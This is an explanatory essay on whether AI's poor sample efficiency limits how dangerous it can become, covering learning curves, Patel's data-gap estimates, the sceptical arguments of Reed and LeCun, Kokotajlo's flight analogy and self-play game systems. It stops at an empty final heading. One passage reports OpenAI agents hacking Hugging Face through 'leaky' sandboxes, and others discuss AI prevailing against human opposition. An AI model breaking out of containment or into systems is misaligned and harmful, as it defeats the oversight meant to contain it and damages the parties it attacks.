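# Whether AI that needs huge amounts of data can still become dangerously capable

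## What sample efficiency is, and the argument about danger

Sample efficiency describes how few examples or trials a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A teenager who can drive after twenty hours of lessons is more sample-efficient than a program that needs millions of miles of recorded driving to get equally good. Today's AI systems, above all the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, need far more examples than a person does to learn the same task. Some people find this reassuring, because a machine that must see a thing done a million times before it can do it should never get the chance to learn many harmful things. Whether they are right depends on what kind of inefficiency the machines have and which harms are being considered.

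### How the systems learn

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, hold what it has learned. The weights start out random. In training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the correct one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the correct output is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

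The training distribution is the range of situations that the training examples come from, and how often each occurs. Internet text contains many recipes and very few full records of hostage negotiations, so a model trained on it gets much more practice with recipes than with negotiations.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Each complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, receives a score, and training makes the actions that led to a high score more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from a verifier, a program that automatically checks whether an answer is right. The system has to succeed occasionally from the start, because if every attempt at a task fails, training has nothing to reinforce.

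Sample efficiency is distinct from the amount of computation a learner uses, though people often confuse the two. Replaying old examples, for instance, can reduce the need for new data while increasing the number of arithmetic operations. Sample efficiency also differs from learning speed in elapsed time, because many machines can practise at once. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, played tens of millions of games against itself in less than a day. Nor does sample efficiency determine final skill, since a learner that needs more examples may end up better if it gets enough practice. Finally, sample efficiency differs from generalisation, which is performing well on cases that were not in the training data. A learner could in principle need few examples and still fail at the hardest form of generalisation, which involves cases unlike anything in that data.

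### Three ways to be inefficient

In many tasks error falls with the number of examples along a curve of roughly this shape:

error(D) = floor + (k/D)^b

D is the number of examples. The floor is the error that remains however many examples the learner gets, k sets the scale of data at which learning begins, and b sets how steeply the error above the floor falls after that. The formula applies only when D is larger than k. Solving for D gives the number of examples needed to reach a target error: D = k / (target − floor)^(1/b).

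The reference learner, which can stand for a person, has a floor of 1%, k = 10 and b = 1. It reaches 2% error after 10/0.01 = 1,000 examples. Each learner below differs from it in only one number.

| Learner | Floor | k | b | Examples for 2% error | For 1.1% | For 1.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1% | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Larger k | 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
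| Smaller b | 1% | 10 | 1/2 | 100,000 | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Higher floor | 5% | 10 | 1 | never | never | never |

With a larger k, the learner needs a thousand times as much data as the reference learner to reach each performance target, but it can still reach the same targets. Anyone who can supply the extra data therefore gets a system as good as the reference learner.

A smaller b is easier to underestimate, because the data penalty grows with the accuracy required. At 2% error the penalty is only a hundredfold, less than in the row above. But each further tenfold cut in the avoidable error takes a hundred times the data, compared with ten times for the reference learner. At b = 1/4 it would take ten thousand times. Such a learner can become passable at a skill with fairly little data and still need far too much to master it.

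The learner with the higher floor looks almost normal early on, with an error of 6% after 1,000 examples. After a billion examples, its error is just above 5% and stays there.

The floor depends both on the learner and on whether the data contain the skill in question. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes between shortages of quantity (too little of the same kind of data), quality (too few examples of the same skills at a higher level) and coverage (skills absent from the data set, such as how to operate machines in a factory). More of the same data fixes a shortage of quantity by moving the learner along its curve. If coverage is missing, the floor is high, and more of the same data will not lower it.

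### How large the gap is

In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (also titled "The sample efficiency black hole"), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares the amount of language that people and AI models learn from. Someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million words by adulthood. Developers train the leading language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio of tokens to words is 50,000 at ten trillion tokens and a million at two hundred trillion.

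Critics dispute the comparison, first because a child takes in much more than words. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta who now runs the company AMI Labs, counts this input in bytes. According to *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about two megabytes a second through the optic nerves. That comes to roughly 100 terabytes, about the size of 20 to 30 trillion tokens of text, and by this measure the gap disappears. LeCun used the figure to argue that text alone is not enough for human-level intelligence, but it also counts against the million-to-one ratio.

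Bytes overstate how much information a child receives, though, since one second of a child's view is much like the next. Patel estimates that all the senses together supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would still leave a gap of around a thousandfold. He also points out that blind and deaf people miss much of this data and are no less intelligent. He answers the objection that evolution did the pre-training for humans by comparing the genome, which holds about three gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, with the weights of a leading model, which take up terabytes. Evolution may have found good learning rules, but the genome is too small to store what a person learns in a lifetime.

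Another objection is that the brain needs less data simply because it is a bigger network. Patel answers with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022. It adds a term to the learning curve above that shrinks as the number of weights grows. For a model that splits its computing budget optimally between size and data, the published exponents (0.34 for size, 0.28 for data) make the size term about 0.82 of the data term. If the network became infinitely large, the size term would drop to zero, the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old value at the same total error, and the data needed would fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten. Both figures are far short of a thousand, at least for networks that learn as current ones do.

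For the question of danger, the amount of data a model needs for each further skill matters more than the initial gap in data between models and people. Patel thinks a trained model needs something like a hundred professors to pick up a new programming language, which an educated person does not. He says each skill takes hundreds of experts to write worked examples and grading rules, and then hundreds to thousands of rollouts, or attempts, per practice task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. He supports this with the job listings and revenues of the firms that sell such data, which show that the laboratories buy a great deal of it but not the minimum a model would need.

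From this he concludes, as his main thesis, that AI has improved mostly because developers broadened the training distribution and raised its quality. He doubts that better learning from each example contributed. Reinforcement learning, in his view, is a way to manufacture data. Developers use computing power to generate rollouts, select the good ones with a verifier, then train the model to reproduce them. He also cites the short lag, about four months, between the best closed models and the best open ones. Competitors can train on a leading model's outputs but cannot copy its training tricks, he reasons, so data must be what matters. This evidence is suggestive at most, because tricks also spread through published papers and staff who change employers.

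### The sceptical argument

The inference from data hunger to safety runs as follows.

1. AI systems need far more data than people do to learn a skill.
2. The skills that would make an AI dangerous lie in fields where nobody can get data on that scale.
3. So AI systems of this kind will not become dangerous.

The argument depends on two assumptions, that AI systems will keep needing huge amounts of data and that skill does not carry over from fields with plenty of data to fields with little.

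Hardly anyone defends the whole argument. Many researchers accept the first premise but don't find it reassuring. Gu, in *More learning, less data*, treats the gap as a research problem that his field has ignored because scaling worked so well. Yarrow Bouchard's *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025) lists data efficiency among six problems on which, in Bouchard's view, language models have made no progress. Its conclusion is about how far away we are from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as competent as a person in all areas, and not about danger. Patel himself doubts that the gap matters much for a large share of office work. Developers can include common tasks in the training data and spread the cost of training over billions of later uses. A model that must read every public code repository to become a competent programmer can therefore still be a profitable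 investment, although a person who needed to would not be.

LeCun is the best-known voice for the conclusion, but he mostly reaches it by a different argument. In 2024, he answered a call for urgent work on controlling very intelligent AI by asking for the hint of a design smarter than a house cat, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. He was already arguing that AI poses no present danger because its abilities are limited, but the abilities he found missing were a model of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. In October 2026, he told reporters in Seoul that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity and that progress will come gradually, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that when asked about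 the OpenAI agents that had hacked the AI company Hugging Face that July, he blamed "leaky" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them. That criticism is about bad engineering and poor supervision, and doesn't address the agents' skill at breaking in.

Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) comes closest to making the full argument. Reed argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data for practising most things. Writing about a task is usually commentary and seldom a record of someone doing it. There is a public archive of program code but none of knife fights or negotiations with militias, and Reed writes, "This fact may save us all." He thinks simulation will not supply the missing data, partly because a machine cannot grade its own progress at a task it does not yet understand. Some of the data also don't exist until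 real customers, voters or opponents react.

Reed's version of the argument does not need the first premise. If there are no relevant data, a learner a thousand times more efficient is no better off, so much of his case would still hold if learning methods improved. But his conclusion is weaker than the one in step 3. He argues against the idea that a superintelligence will suddenly emerge from a sealed data centre, and expects AI to gain the missing skills as companies use it across the economy and collect data on the results. He is almost certain that the world will look nothing like normal in fifty years. He says his claim about missing data is partly a guess.

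The replies to the sceptic challenge different steps of the argument. Counting sensory input or evolution as part of a child's training data challenges the first premise. Self-play, large-scale search, machine-made problems and pooling experience among many copies challenge the second, because they produce data that nobody could have collected. Copying a finished model also challenges the second premise when the obstacle is expense. If training in one field builds skill in another, the assumption about carry-over is false. And if AI systems could invent a more efficient way to learn, the first premise might be true now and false later. Forethought expects that the first AI to match human AI researchers will still be worse than them at generalising and at learning from few examples, but does not think this would stop progress from accelerating.

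The sceptic's burden of proof depends on which of the three learning curves describes the system. If the system only has a large k, the sceptic must show that the data cannot be obtained at any price. If b is small, the sceptic need only show that the data will run out before the system masters the task. If the floor is high, no amount of the available data will be enough.

### What counts as dangerous

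Dangerous competence here means enough skill to cause severe harm in at least one domain, whether someone misuses the system or it acts on its own. Skill at breaking into computer networks or designing pathogens would qualify. A general ability to prevail against human opposition would be much harder to achieve, because it would take persuasion, planning, logistics and many other skills, used against people who notice and respond.

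The second premise can rule out a system that prevails against humanity if it holds for just one field that such a system could not do without, but to rule out dangerous competence it must hold for every harmful field, without exception. Both Reed and LeCun make an exception for software, which is also what an attacker breaks into. Reed singles out coding as the field where the text in the training data is the task itself. LeCun, in 박's report, exempts mathematics and software development from his complaint that AI only replays what people already know.

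## The comparison with birds and aeroplanes

Aeroplanes fly even though they waste so much energy that a bird doing the same would soon starve. A machine might likewise become very competent without the brain's data efficiency. AI researchers have compared their work with the invention of flight for decades, but they have drawn quite different lessons from it.

Early uses of the comparison were about the aims of AI research. In the 1990s the computer scientists Kenneth Ford and Patrick Hayes used it to criticise the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Science News' *Mind-Expanding Machines* reports Ford's view that early flight enthusiasts found it too hard to discover aerodynamics by building copies of bird wings, and that copying human thought may be just as poor a way to discover the principles of intelligence. Other AI researchers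 disputed this, but Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make a point similar to Ford's in their widely used textbook, remarking that aeronautical engineers do not aim to build machines that pigeons would mistake for pigeons.

The history was more complicated than that, since the glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal and the Wright brothers all studied birds closely. In any case, the advice to look for principles does not imply that a crude machine will be good enough.

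### Shorty and Longs

That further claim comes from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He argued against the view that transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, is far off because the brain is complex, mysterious and efficient. He invented two characters, Shorty, who expects such AI soon, and Longs, who does not, and compared their debate with a similar one about flying machines in the late 1800s.

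| | Flight, late 1800s | AI, around 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Why Shorty is hopeful | Birds are winged creatures that paddle through the air, so winged machines could do the same | Brains are giant neural networks, so giant artificial ones could reach human-level skill |
| Differences that Longs sees | Birds flap, while machines have propellers and fixed wings; feathers may matter in ways that struts and motors leave out | Brains may not learn by backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust an artificial network's weights; chemistry inside and around the neurons may matter |
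| Shorty's key variables | Engine power and engine weight | Network size and training time |
| Shorty's forecast | A few years of detail work once engines match bird muscle | A few years of detail work once a brain-sized network can train for a human lifetime |
| What Longs finds unexplained | How birds soar without flapping and steer without crashing | How brains learn faster and from less data |
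| What Longs fears it will take | Generations of crashed machines, as in evolution | Generations of brain-sized networks, as in evolution |

Longs's remark about learning from less data is the first premise of the sceptical argument. The comparable ability in the debate about flight is soaring, which aeroplanes flew without. Soaring baffled people who watched buzzards fly without flapping and did not realise that air also moves upwards.

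### Engines and bird muscle

Shorty was right about flight. Kokotajlo had guessed that the power-to-weight ratio of engines had held flight back. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the Wright brothers' engine and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected figures for other engines of the period. The ratio rises over time, and powered flight began at about the time engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

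Elementary physics shows why this ratio matters so much. In level flight the engine has to overcome drag, which equals the weight of the craft divided by its lift-to-drag ratio, a measure of how good the airframe is. The power needed for each kilogram of craft is then

power / mass = g × speed / (lift-to-drag ratio)

with g at 9.8 metres per second squared. At 15 metres per second, a craft with a lift-to-drag ratio of 10 needs about 15 watts per kilogram, and a clumsier one with a ratio of 5 needs about 29. If the engine makes up a fifth of the total weight, it must deliver about 74 watts per kilogram of engine in the good craft and 147 in the clumsy one, ignoring losses in the propeller. Doubling the engine's power for the same weight therefore makes up for an airframe half as good.

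Kokotajlo generalises this, arguing that more of the key variable makes the design problem easier, so inventors need fewer insights. He claims that extra power makes working designs easier to find, not that it makes any particular bad design work. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with an engine a hundred times stronger. To illustrate his claim, Kokotajlo imagined a very overpowered craft hanging from two rotors and steadied by a low centre of gravity. He later admitted that a low centre of gravity does not steady such a craft, so even a brute-force flying machine needs a solution to the problem of control.

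The data are rough. Nanjajjar could not find power or weight figures for many early engines, many of the steam-engine figures use the weight of the whole locomotive, and the value for bird muscle comes from one species. Kokotajlo guesses that using locomotive weights throws those figures off by about a factor of two, and doubts that this changes the conclusion. A bigger limitation is that power alone was not enough. In 1903 the American scientist Samuel Langley had an engine about four times as powerful as the Wrights' at a similar weight, but his aeroplane fell into the Potomac River twice, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. This is compatible with Kokotajlo's claim about the decade, but a forecast that Langley would succeed because of his engine would have been wrong.

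Applying Shorty's variables to AI also has a problem. Training for longer helps only if there is something left to learn from, so "training time" assumes a supply of data or practice. Engine builders could improve their engines without any comparable supply.

### What the brain's efficiency is evidence for

Kokotajlo's argument, which the engine data illustrate, is mainly about evidence. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it would be less likely were the hypothesis false. Suppose that data efficiency is unnecessary, and that a simple network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long, would be as capable as a person. Kokotajlo thinks human brains would still look exactly as they do.

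A brain ten times bigger would use ten times the energy, hamper movement and make birth harder still. Ten times the experience would require a much longer childhood, with more chances of being eaten before reproducing. Natural selection therefore favours instincts and efficient learning over size and long practice. It already acts on millions of individuals over millions of generations, so finding intricate improvements to the brain's wiring takes almost no extra resources. Some of that intricacy may have little to do with competence. Instincts help to make animals care about reproducing, and a highly intelligent animal born without them might not.

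AI developers face different constraints. Another thousand practice runs in a simulator takes electricity and machine time, while a better learning rule may take years of research, so developers could reasonably end up with the crude design that natural selection did not favour.

If data-efficient brains are about equally likely whether or not data efficiency is necessary for transformative AI, their existence is little evidence for either view. This removes one argument that data efficiency is necessary, but does not show that it is unnecessary. According to Kokotajlo, a sound objection must show both that data efficiency is probably required for transformative AI and that developers will not find it fairly soon after networks have enough size and training time.

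Both conditions also apply to the argument about danger, if we replace transformative AI with dangerous competence. The first is then harder to meet, because efficient learning might be essential for commanding an army but unnecessary for breaking into a bank's computers.

### The argument from a changing world

Kokotajlo then sketches an objection that would meet these conditions, based on data efficiency and inspired by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. He grants that some useful jobs, such as call-centre work and truck driving, come with plenty of data. But transformative AI would have to do things like manage corporations, lead armies, design chips and write papers on AI theory. By the time a slow learner had enough experience of one of these tasks, the world might have changed so much that its skills were obsolete, and it would have made many damaging mistakes along the way.

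Suppose an AI system needs the results of 10,000 major decisions to become a good chief executive, and one company supplies 20 a year. Learning from that company alone would take 500 years. A thousand copies running a thousand companies could make those decisions in six months, if they could pool what they learned. But if the results of a decision take three years to appear, adding copies won't shorten the wait, and the market may have changed by then. Each company would also have had to live with ten decisions made by a novice. War is harder still to learn this way, because wars are few and the enemy adapts.

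The argument is less convincing for the other items on Kokotajlo's list. Engineers already test chip designs in software before manufacturing them, and researchers can check many ideas about AI with computer experiments. These tasks give quick feedback, and failure has minor consequences. Slow feedback and the consequences of mistakes therefore matter most for skills that a learner can only practise in the real world, with other people reacting.

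On the second condition, the objection is that efficient learning is decades away. Researchers have sought it for decades without success. Larger networks learn from fewer examples, but if the existing trend continues, networks a few orders of magnitude larger would still learn less efficiently than people. An automated search for better designs might have to run at roughly the scale of evolution. Nobody has shown that efficient learning requires a large network, so if researchers can't achieve it in small ones, size alone is unlikely to help.

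Patel's estimate that an infinitely large network would need only a little less data supports the point about size. The point about decades of failure looked weaker later in 2021, when researchers published EfficientZero, a program that learned a set of Atari video games to roughly human level from about two hours of play on each. Those games are a narrow test with a clear score, but they had been a standard example of how slowly machines learn.

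Kokotajlo calls the objection a good argument but does not yet accept it. He had made up its factual claims as things that would persuade him if true, and had not checked them. Some seemed false to him, though he does not say which. He also suspects that in 1895 someone could have argued just as plausibly that a flying machine would need a bird's energy efficiency, or that flight control would take far too long to solve. Aeroplanes did not need that efficiency, and inventors solved control soon enough. This is the only reason he explains, and it depends on flight being a good guide to AI.

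### Where the comparison is weak

Flight is a single observable outcome, and the equation above gives the requirements for it. No equation gives the network size or training needed to reach a given level of competence in each of many skills. Shorty's forecast depends on network size and training time being the right variables, and Kokotajlo admits that his post does not argue that they are. A defender can reply that many dangerous skills can be measured one at a time, such as breaking into a computer. That reply works for narrow harms, but it does little to support the claim that an inefficient learner could prevail against determined human opposition, because nobody knows all the skills that would take.

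Nuclear fusion makes a good counter-example because physicists do know the key variables. A fusion reactor has to keep a plasma, a gas of charged particles, dense enough, hot enough and confined for long enough. Stars do this with their own gravity, but engineers have to use magnets or lasers and reach temperatures of around 150 million degrees, about ten times that of the sun's core. After some seventy years of work, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. Replacing nature's method with brute force created new problems, including unstable plasma.

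Shorty could answer that fusion was slow because its variables were hard to raise, whereas the computing power available for training has grown quickly. This answer is fair for computing power but weaker for real-world data, which nobody can multiply by buying more chips. Kokotajlo himself calls the case of flight weak evidence and would like someone to investigate many attempts to build a machine version of something in nature. The success of flight and the long struggle with fusion are little evidence of which outcome is typical.

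Evolution also produced flight at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, but human-level intelligence only once. This suggests that flight is the easier problem. But how often a trait evolves also depends on whether its benefits to the animal outweigh its drawbacks, and a large brain uses a lot of energy. No animal has evolved wheels and axles, for example, though people invented them thousands of years ago. The first species intelligent enough to ask this question would also probably find that no other had reached its level, even if others might have done so within a few million years. The objection should still reduce confidence that developers will work out the missing details quickly. It is less relevant to whether those details include data efficiency.

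Birds still outdo aircraft at many things. According to Live Science's *Many Mysteries of Flight Remain*, a barn swallow can roll at more than 5,000 degrees a second, compared with about 720 for the A-4 Skyhawk, an aerobatic jet. Many birds routinely experience forces above 10 times gravity, about the limit for some military aircraft. The BIRD Lab at the University of California, Davis, studies bird flight because it has many desirable characteristics that aircraft designers have yet to achieve.

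Aeroplanes don't flap their wings partly because engineers do not understand flapping flight well enough to reproduce it, outside a few recent experiments, as Eck explains in *Flappy Birds and Flippy Fish Obey Same Laws of Fluid Dynamics*. Another reason is that muscles pull while an engine turns a shaft, and Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird* points out that the machinery to convert one motion into the other would probably be too heavy to fly. Engineers are still making progress, and a team from the universities EPFL and MIT has designed a flapping robot of less than 300 grams that swims underwater and then takes off into the air, according to sUAS News' *A flapping robot swims and flies like a diving bird* (2026).

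A crude design can leave real gaps in ability for more than a century, but such gaps did not make aeroplanes harmless. In 1911, eight years after the Wrights' first flight, an Italian pilot dropped bombs on targets in Libya from a machine that could neither hover nor perch. The lack of an ability protects people only from harms that require that ability. Bombing did not require a swallow's agility, but an AI may well need to learn from few examples to fight opponents who keep changing their methods.

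### The company that wants aeroplanes to flap

Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco research laboratory, takes nearly the opposite lesson from birds and aims to build models that learn from much less data. The brothers Ben and Asher Spector founded it with Aidan Smith, and it launched in January 2026 with $180 million. Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026) gives its valuation at launch as $1.5 billion. By October it had raised another $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation and still had no product, according to Stanciuc's *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (2026).

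David Cahn, in *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, written for the venture firm Sequoia, says the name Flapping Airplanes refers to a more biological notion of machine intelligence. Index Ventures, another investor in the company, writes in *Taking Flight* that the name signals a willingness to build a different kind of aeroplane. *Better Wings*, from Alphabet's venture fund GV, contrasts the company's "new kind of airframe" with the belief that AI needs only more data and computing power. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, the company estimates that people are between 100,000 and a million times more data-efficient than AI. It is considering new loss functions (the formulas that measure a model's error in training) and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting the weights.

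Much of this is compatible with Kokotajlo's argument. Human brains are excellent evidence that efficient learning is possible, which is enough reason to research it, even though they are poor evidence that it is necessary. Cahn goes further and says that data, not computing power, now limits progress, because developers have used up the internet. He has a stake in the company and offers no measurements. Asher Spector's own case, as Stanciuc relays it, is commercial. He expects demand for AI to outgrow the supply of chips and data, which would make efficiency profitable even if inefficient systems could become just as capable.

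If Cahn is right about the bottleneck, the sceptic has good reason to say that data efficiency is necessary, at least for the next large advance. But Cahn is also betting that a small team can achieve it, in a field where he thinks the important projects may take five to ten years. If one does, the first premise of the sceptical argument would no longer be true.

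## Superhuman game play from millions of self-played games

Anyone with enough computers can give a data-hungry AI almost any amount of practice at tasks that can be simulated, most clearly board games and video games. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, a program produces its own experience by playing against copies of itself. The idea is much older than today's neural networks. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) mentions a draughts program that learned partly in this way at IBM in the 1950s, and a backgammon program that matched human experts in the 1990s.

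In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) reports that experts had thought this was at least ten years away. AlphaGo had first studied tens of thousands of human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and started from the rules and random moves. After training, it won 100 games to nil against the version that had beaten Lee. In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

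### AlphaZero's training loop

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop with four steps.

1. The network receives a position and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each move, together written p. The other is a number v, between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win, which estimates how the game will end.
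2. A tree search improves on p by looking ahead. It follows 800 lines of play from the position, preferring moves that it has tried less often, that have a high probability in p, and that have led to positions with a high v. The result is a new set of move probabilities, π, based on how often the search tried each move. The program then picks its move at random according to π.
3. The same network plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
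4. Training adjusts the weights so that p moves towards π and v moves towards z. The network with the new weights plays the next games.

The quantity that training tries to make small is the loss function:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, it equals (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term, the cross-entropy, grows as the network's move probabilities get further from those of the search. If the search gives three moves 70%, 20% and 10%, a network that guessed 30%, 40% and 30% scores about 1.15. Matching the search exactly would score about 0.80, the lowest possible value for those search probabilities. The third term penalises large weights, which helps to stop the network from fitting chance details of particular games. In this term, θ stands for all the weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their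 squares, and the constant c sets the strength of the penalty.

At first the network's guesses are worthless, and the only reliable information comes from finished games, which can be scored exactly by the rules. The network can therefore learn to judge positions close to the end before earlier ones. The search, which looks ahead from the current position, then gives useful answers a few moves sooner, and the improvement spreads backwards through the game. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training makes that move the new first guess, and the next search starts from there.

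### Fifteen thousand years in nine hours

DeepMind trained AlphaZero to play chess in 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, about 2.9 billion positions in all. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors, called TPUs, to play the games and another 64 to train the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours. The full run took nine hours and 44 million games.

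In a 100-game match against Stockfish afterwards, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The match conditions may have widened the margin. Both programs had a fixed minute for each move, so Stockfish could not spend longer on critical positions, and Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed.

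A grandmaster who plays 100 tournament games a year for 40 years plays 4,000. With ten practice games for each of those, the total is 44,000. AlphaZero played 44 million, a thousand times as many. A person playing eight one-hour games a day would need about 15,000 years to play that many.

AlphaZero shortened this to hours by playing quickly and running many games at once. In training, it spent 40 milliseconds on each move, so a game of 80 moves lasted 3.2 seconds, about 1,100 times faster than a one-hour game. If each of the 5,000 processors played one game at a time, they finished about 5.6 million games an hour. At that rate, 44 million games take 7.8 hours, close to the nine hours that Silver and colleagues report.

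This practice produced a narrow skill. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess did not improve its play at shogi.

### Games with hidden information

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy a building in each other's base. Unlike chess players, who can see the whole board, each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which a program that acts several times a second makes about 20,000 decisions.

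OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for Dota 2, used no search. Copies of one network controlled its five heroes. In 80% of training games the latest network played itself, and in the rest it played older versions. A win or loss comes too late to provide much information about any one decision, so the developers also scored events such as deaths and the collection of resources. These extra signals were important for successful training, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021).

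An early version of OpenAI's Dota program played about 180 years of the game a day on 128,000 processor cores and 256 graphics processors (The Register, *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*, 2018). It lost to professionals in August 2018. In April 2019, its successor beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI (2019) attributes the change to eight times as much training computation, and says its researchers had expected to need new algorithms but mainly needed scale. By then the program had played about 45,000 years of Dota. If a person needs 12,000 hours to turn professional, the figure OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman used in BGR's *AI Bots From A Lab Backed By Elon Musk*, this equals the practice of about 33,000 professionals.

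The program then played the public for four days and won 99.4% of 7,257 games. OpenAI counted the 3,140 games that opponents abandoned as wins. Without those games, the win rate is 99.0%.

These games used a restricted version of Dota. OpenAI Five could handle only 17 of the 117 heroes. It did not support items that let a player control several units at once, and hand-written scripts made some decisions, such as the order in which heroes bought items. Seventeen heroes allow about 4.9 million pairings of two teams, while 117 allow about 2 × 10¹⁶. At 45 minutes a game, 45,000 years is about 530 million games. That is roughly a hundred games for each pairing in the restricted version, but would be only one for every 40 million pairings in the full version.

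The network did not have to practise every pairing separately, and OpenAI saw very little slowdown when it went from 5 heroes to 18. But when it tried up to 25, the new heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of human players and were not at professional level in time for the match. OpenAI had not found out why, but its guesses included too small a network and too little training.

Berner and colleagues also tested whether the program could learn from less experience. In small trials of early training, using the same game data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the network from learning to play competently. Larger batches of fresh data sped up learning, though less than proportionally. The final system therefore used each piece of data about once and relied on the simulator for more. Some of its 45,000 years of play were unnecessary,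 however. The developers had repeatedly changed the program and the game rules during training, and a new network trained from scratch on the finished design needed only a fifth of the computation to win over 98% of its games against the original.

StarCraft II, in which two players build armies and fight over a partly hidden map, poses a different problem for self-play because its strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that favours rock learns to play paper against itself, then scissors, and eventually rock again, without improving.

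*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the league DeepMind used to train its program AlphaStar. Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, trained to beat every agent in the league. Three other agents looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, and six more looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. The league also kept frozen copies of earlier agents as opponents, so a main agent that forgot how to beat an old strategy would start losing to it.

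Before the league began, AlphaStar learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded human games, which alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. During self-play, training also penalised it for straying too far from human play. DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar* says there would have been "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without such prior knowledge. In a smaller experiment by Vinyals and colleagues, a version without human data got a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for the version with all of it, on a scale where a program that never acts gets 0. Random attempts almost never find a successful new strategy because an agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and may need thousands of good ones in a row before the strategy pays off.

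A first version beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 in December 2018. It could see all visible units at once, whereas people have to move a camera, and Komincz beat a prototype limited to a camera view. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January post about these matches, says each agent had trained on up to 200 years of play. DeepMind gave no such total for the later version, but the training speed allows an estimate. The system processed about 50,000 decisions a second for each agent and used each decision twice. Decisions were on average 0.37 seconds of play apart, so 44 days of training come to about 1,100 years of play per agent.

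That version used a camera view and had a limit on its rate of actions. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. Scientific American puts it in the top 0.15% of 90,000 European players, so more than a hundred people could still have ranked above it. It played anonymously on four maps, so the test did not show how it would do against opponents who could study it and play it repeatedly. Komincz said he could still spot weaknesses.

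| | AlphaZero (chess) | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar (final version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Rules and random weights | Random weights, hand-designed rewards, some scripts | Imitation of 971,000 human games |
| Practice | 44 million games | About 45,000 years of play | About 1,100 years per agent (estimate) |
| Training time | 9 hours | 180 days, spread over ten months | 44 days |
| Computing | 5,000 TPUs for play, 64 for training | 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 7 × 10²² operations | 32 TPUs for each of 12 agents |
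| Examples per training step | 4,096 positions | Up to 2.9 million time steps | 512 sequences of play |
| Result | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish | 2–0 against world champions, 99.4% of public games | Grandmaster, above 99.8% of ranked players |
| Main limits | One network per game | 17 of 117 heroes, no control of several units | Four maps, no test of repeated play |

### Whether self-played games count as data

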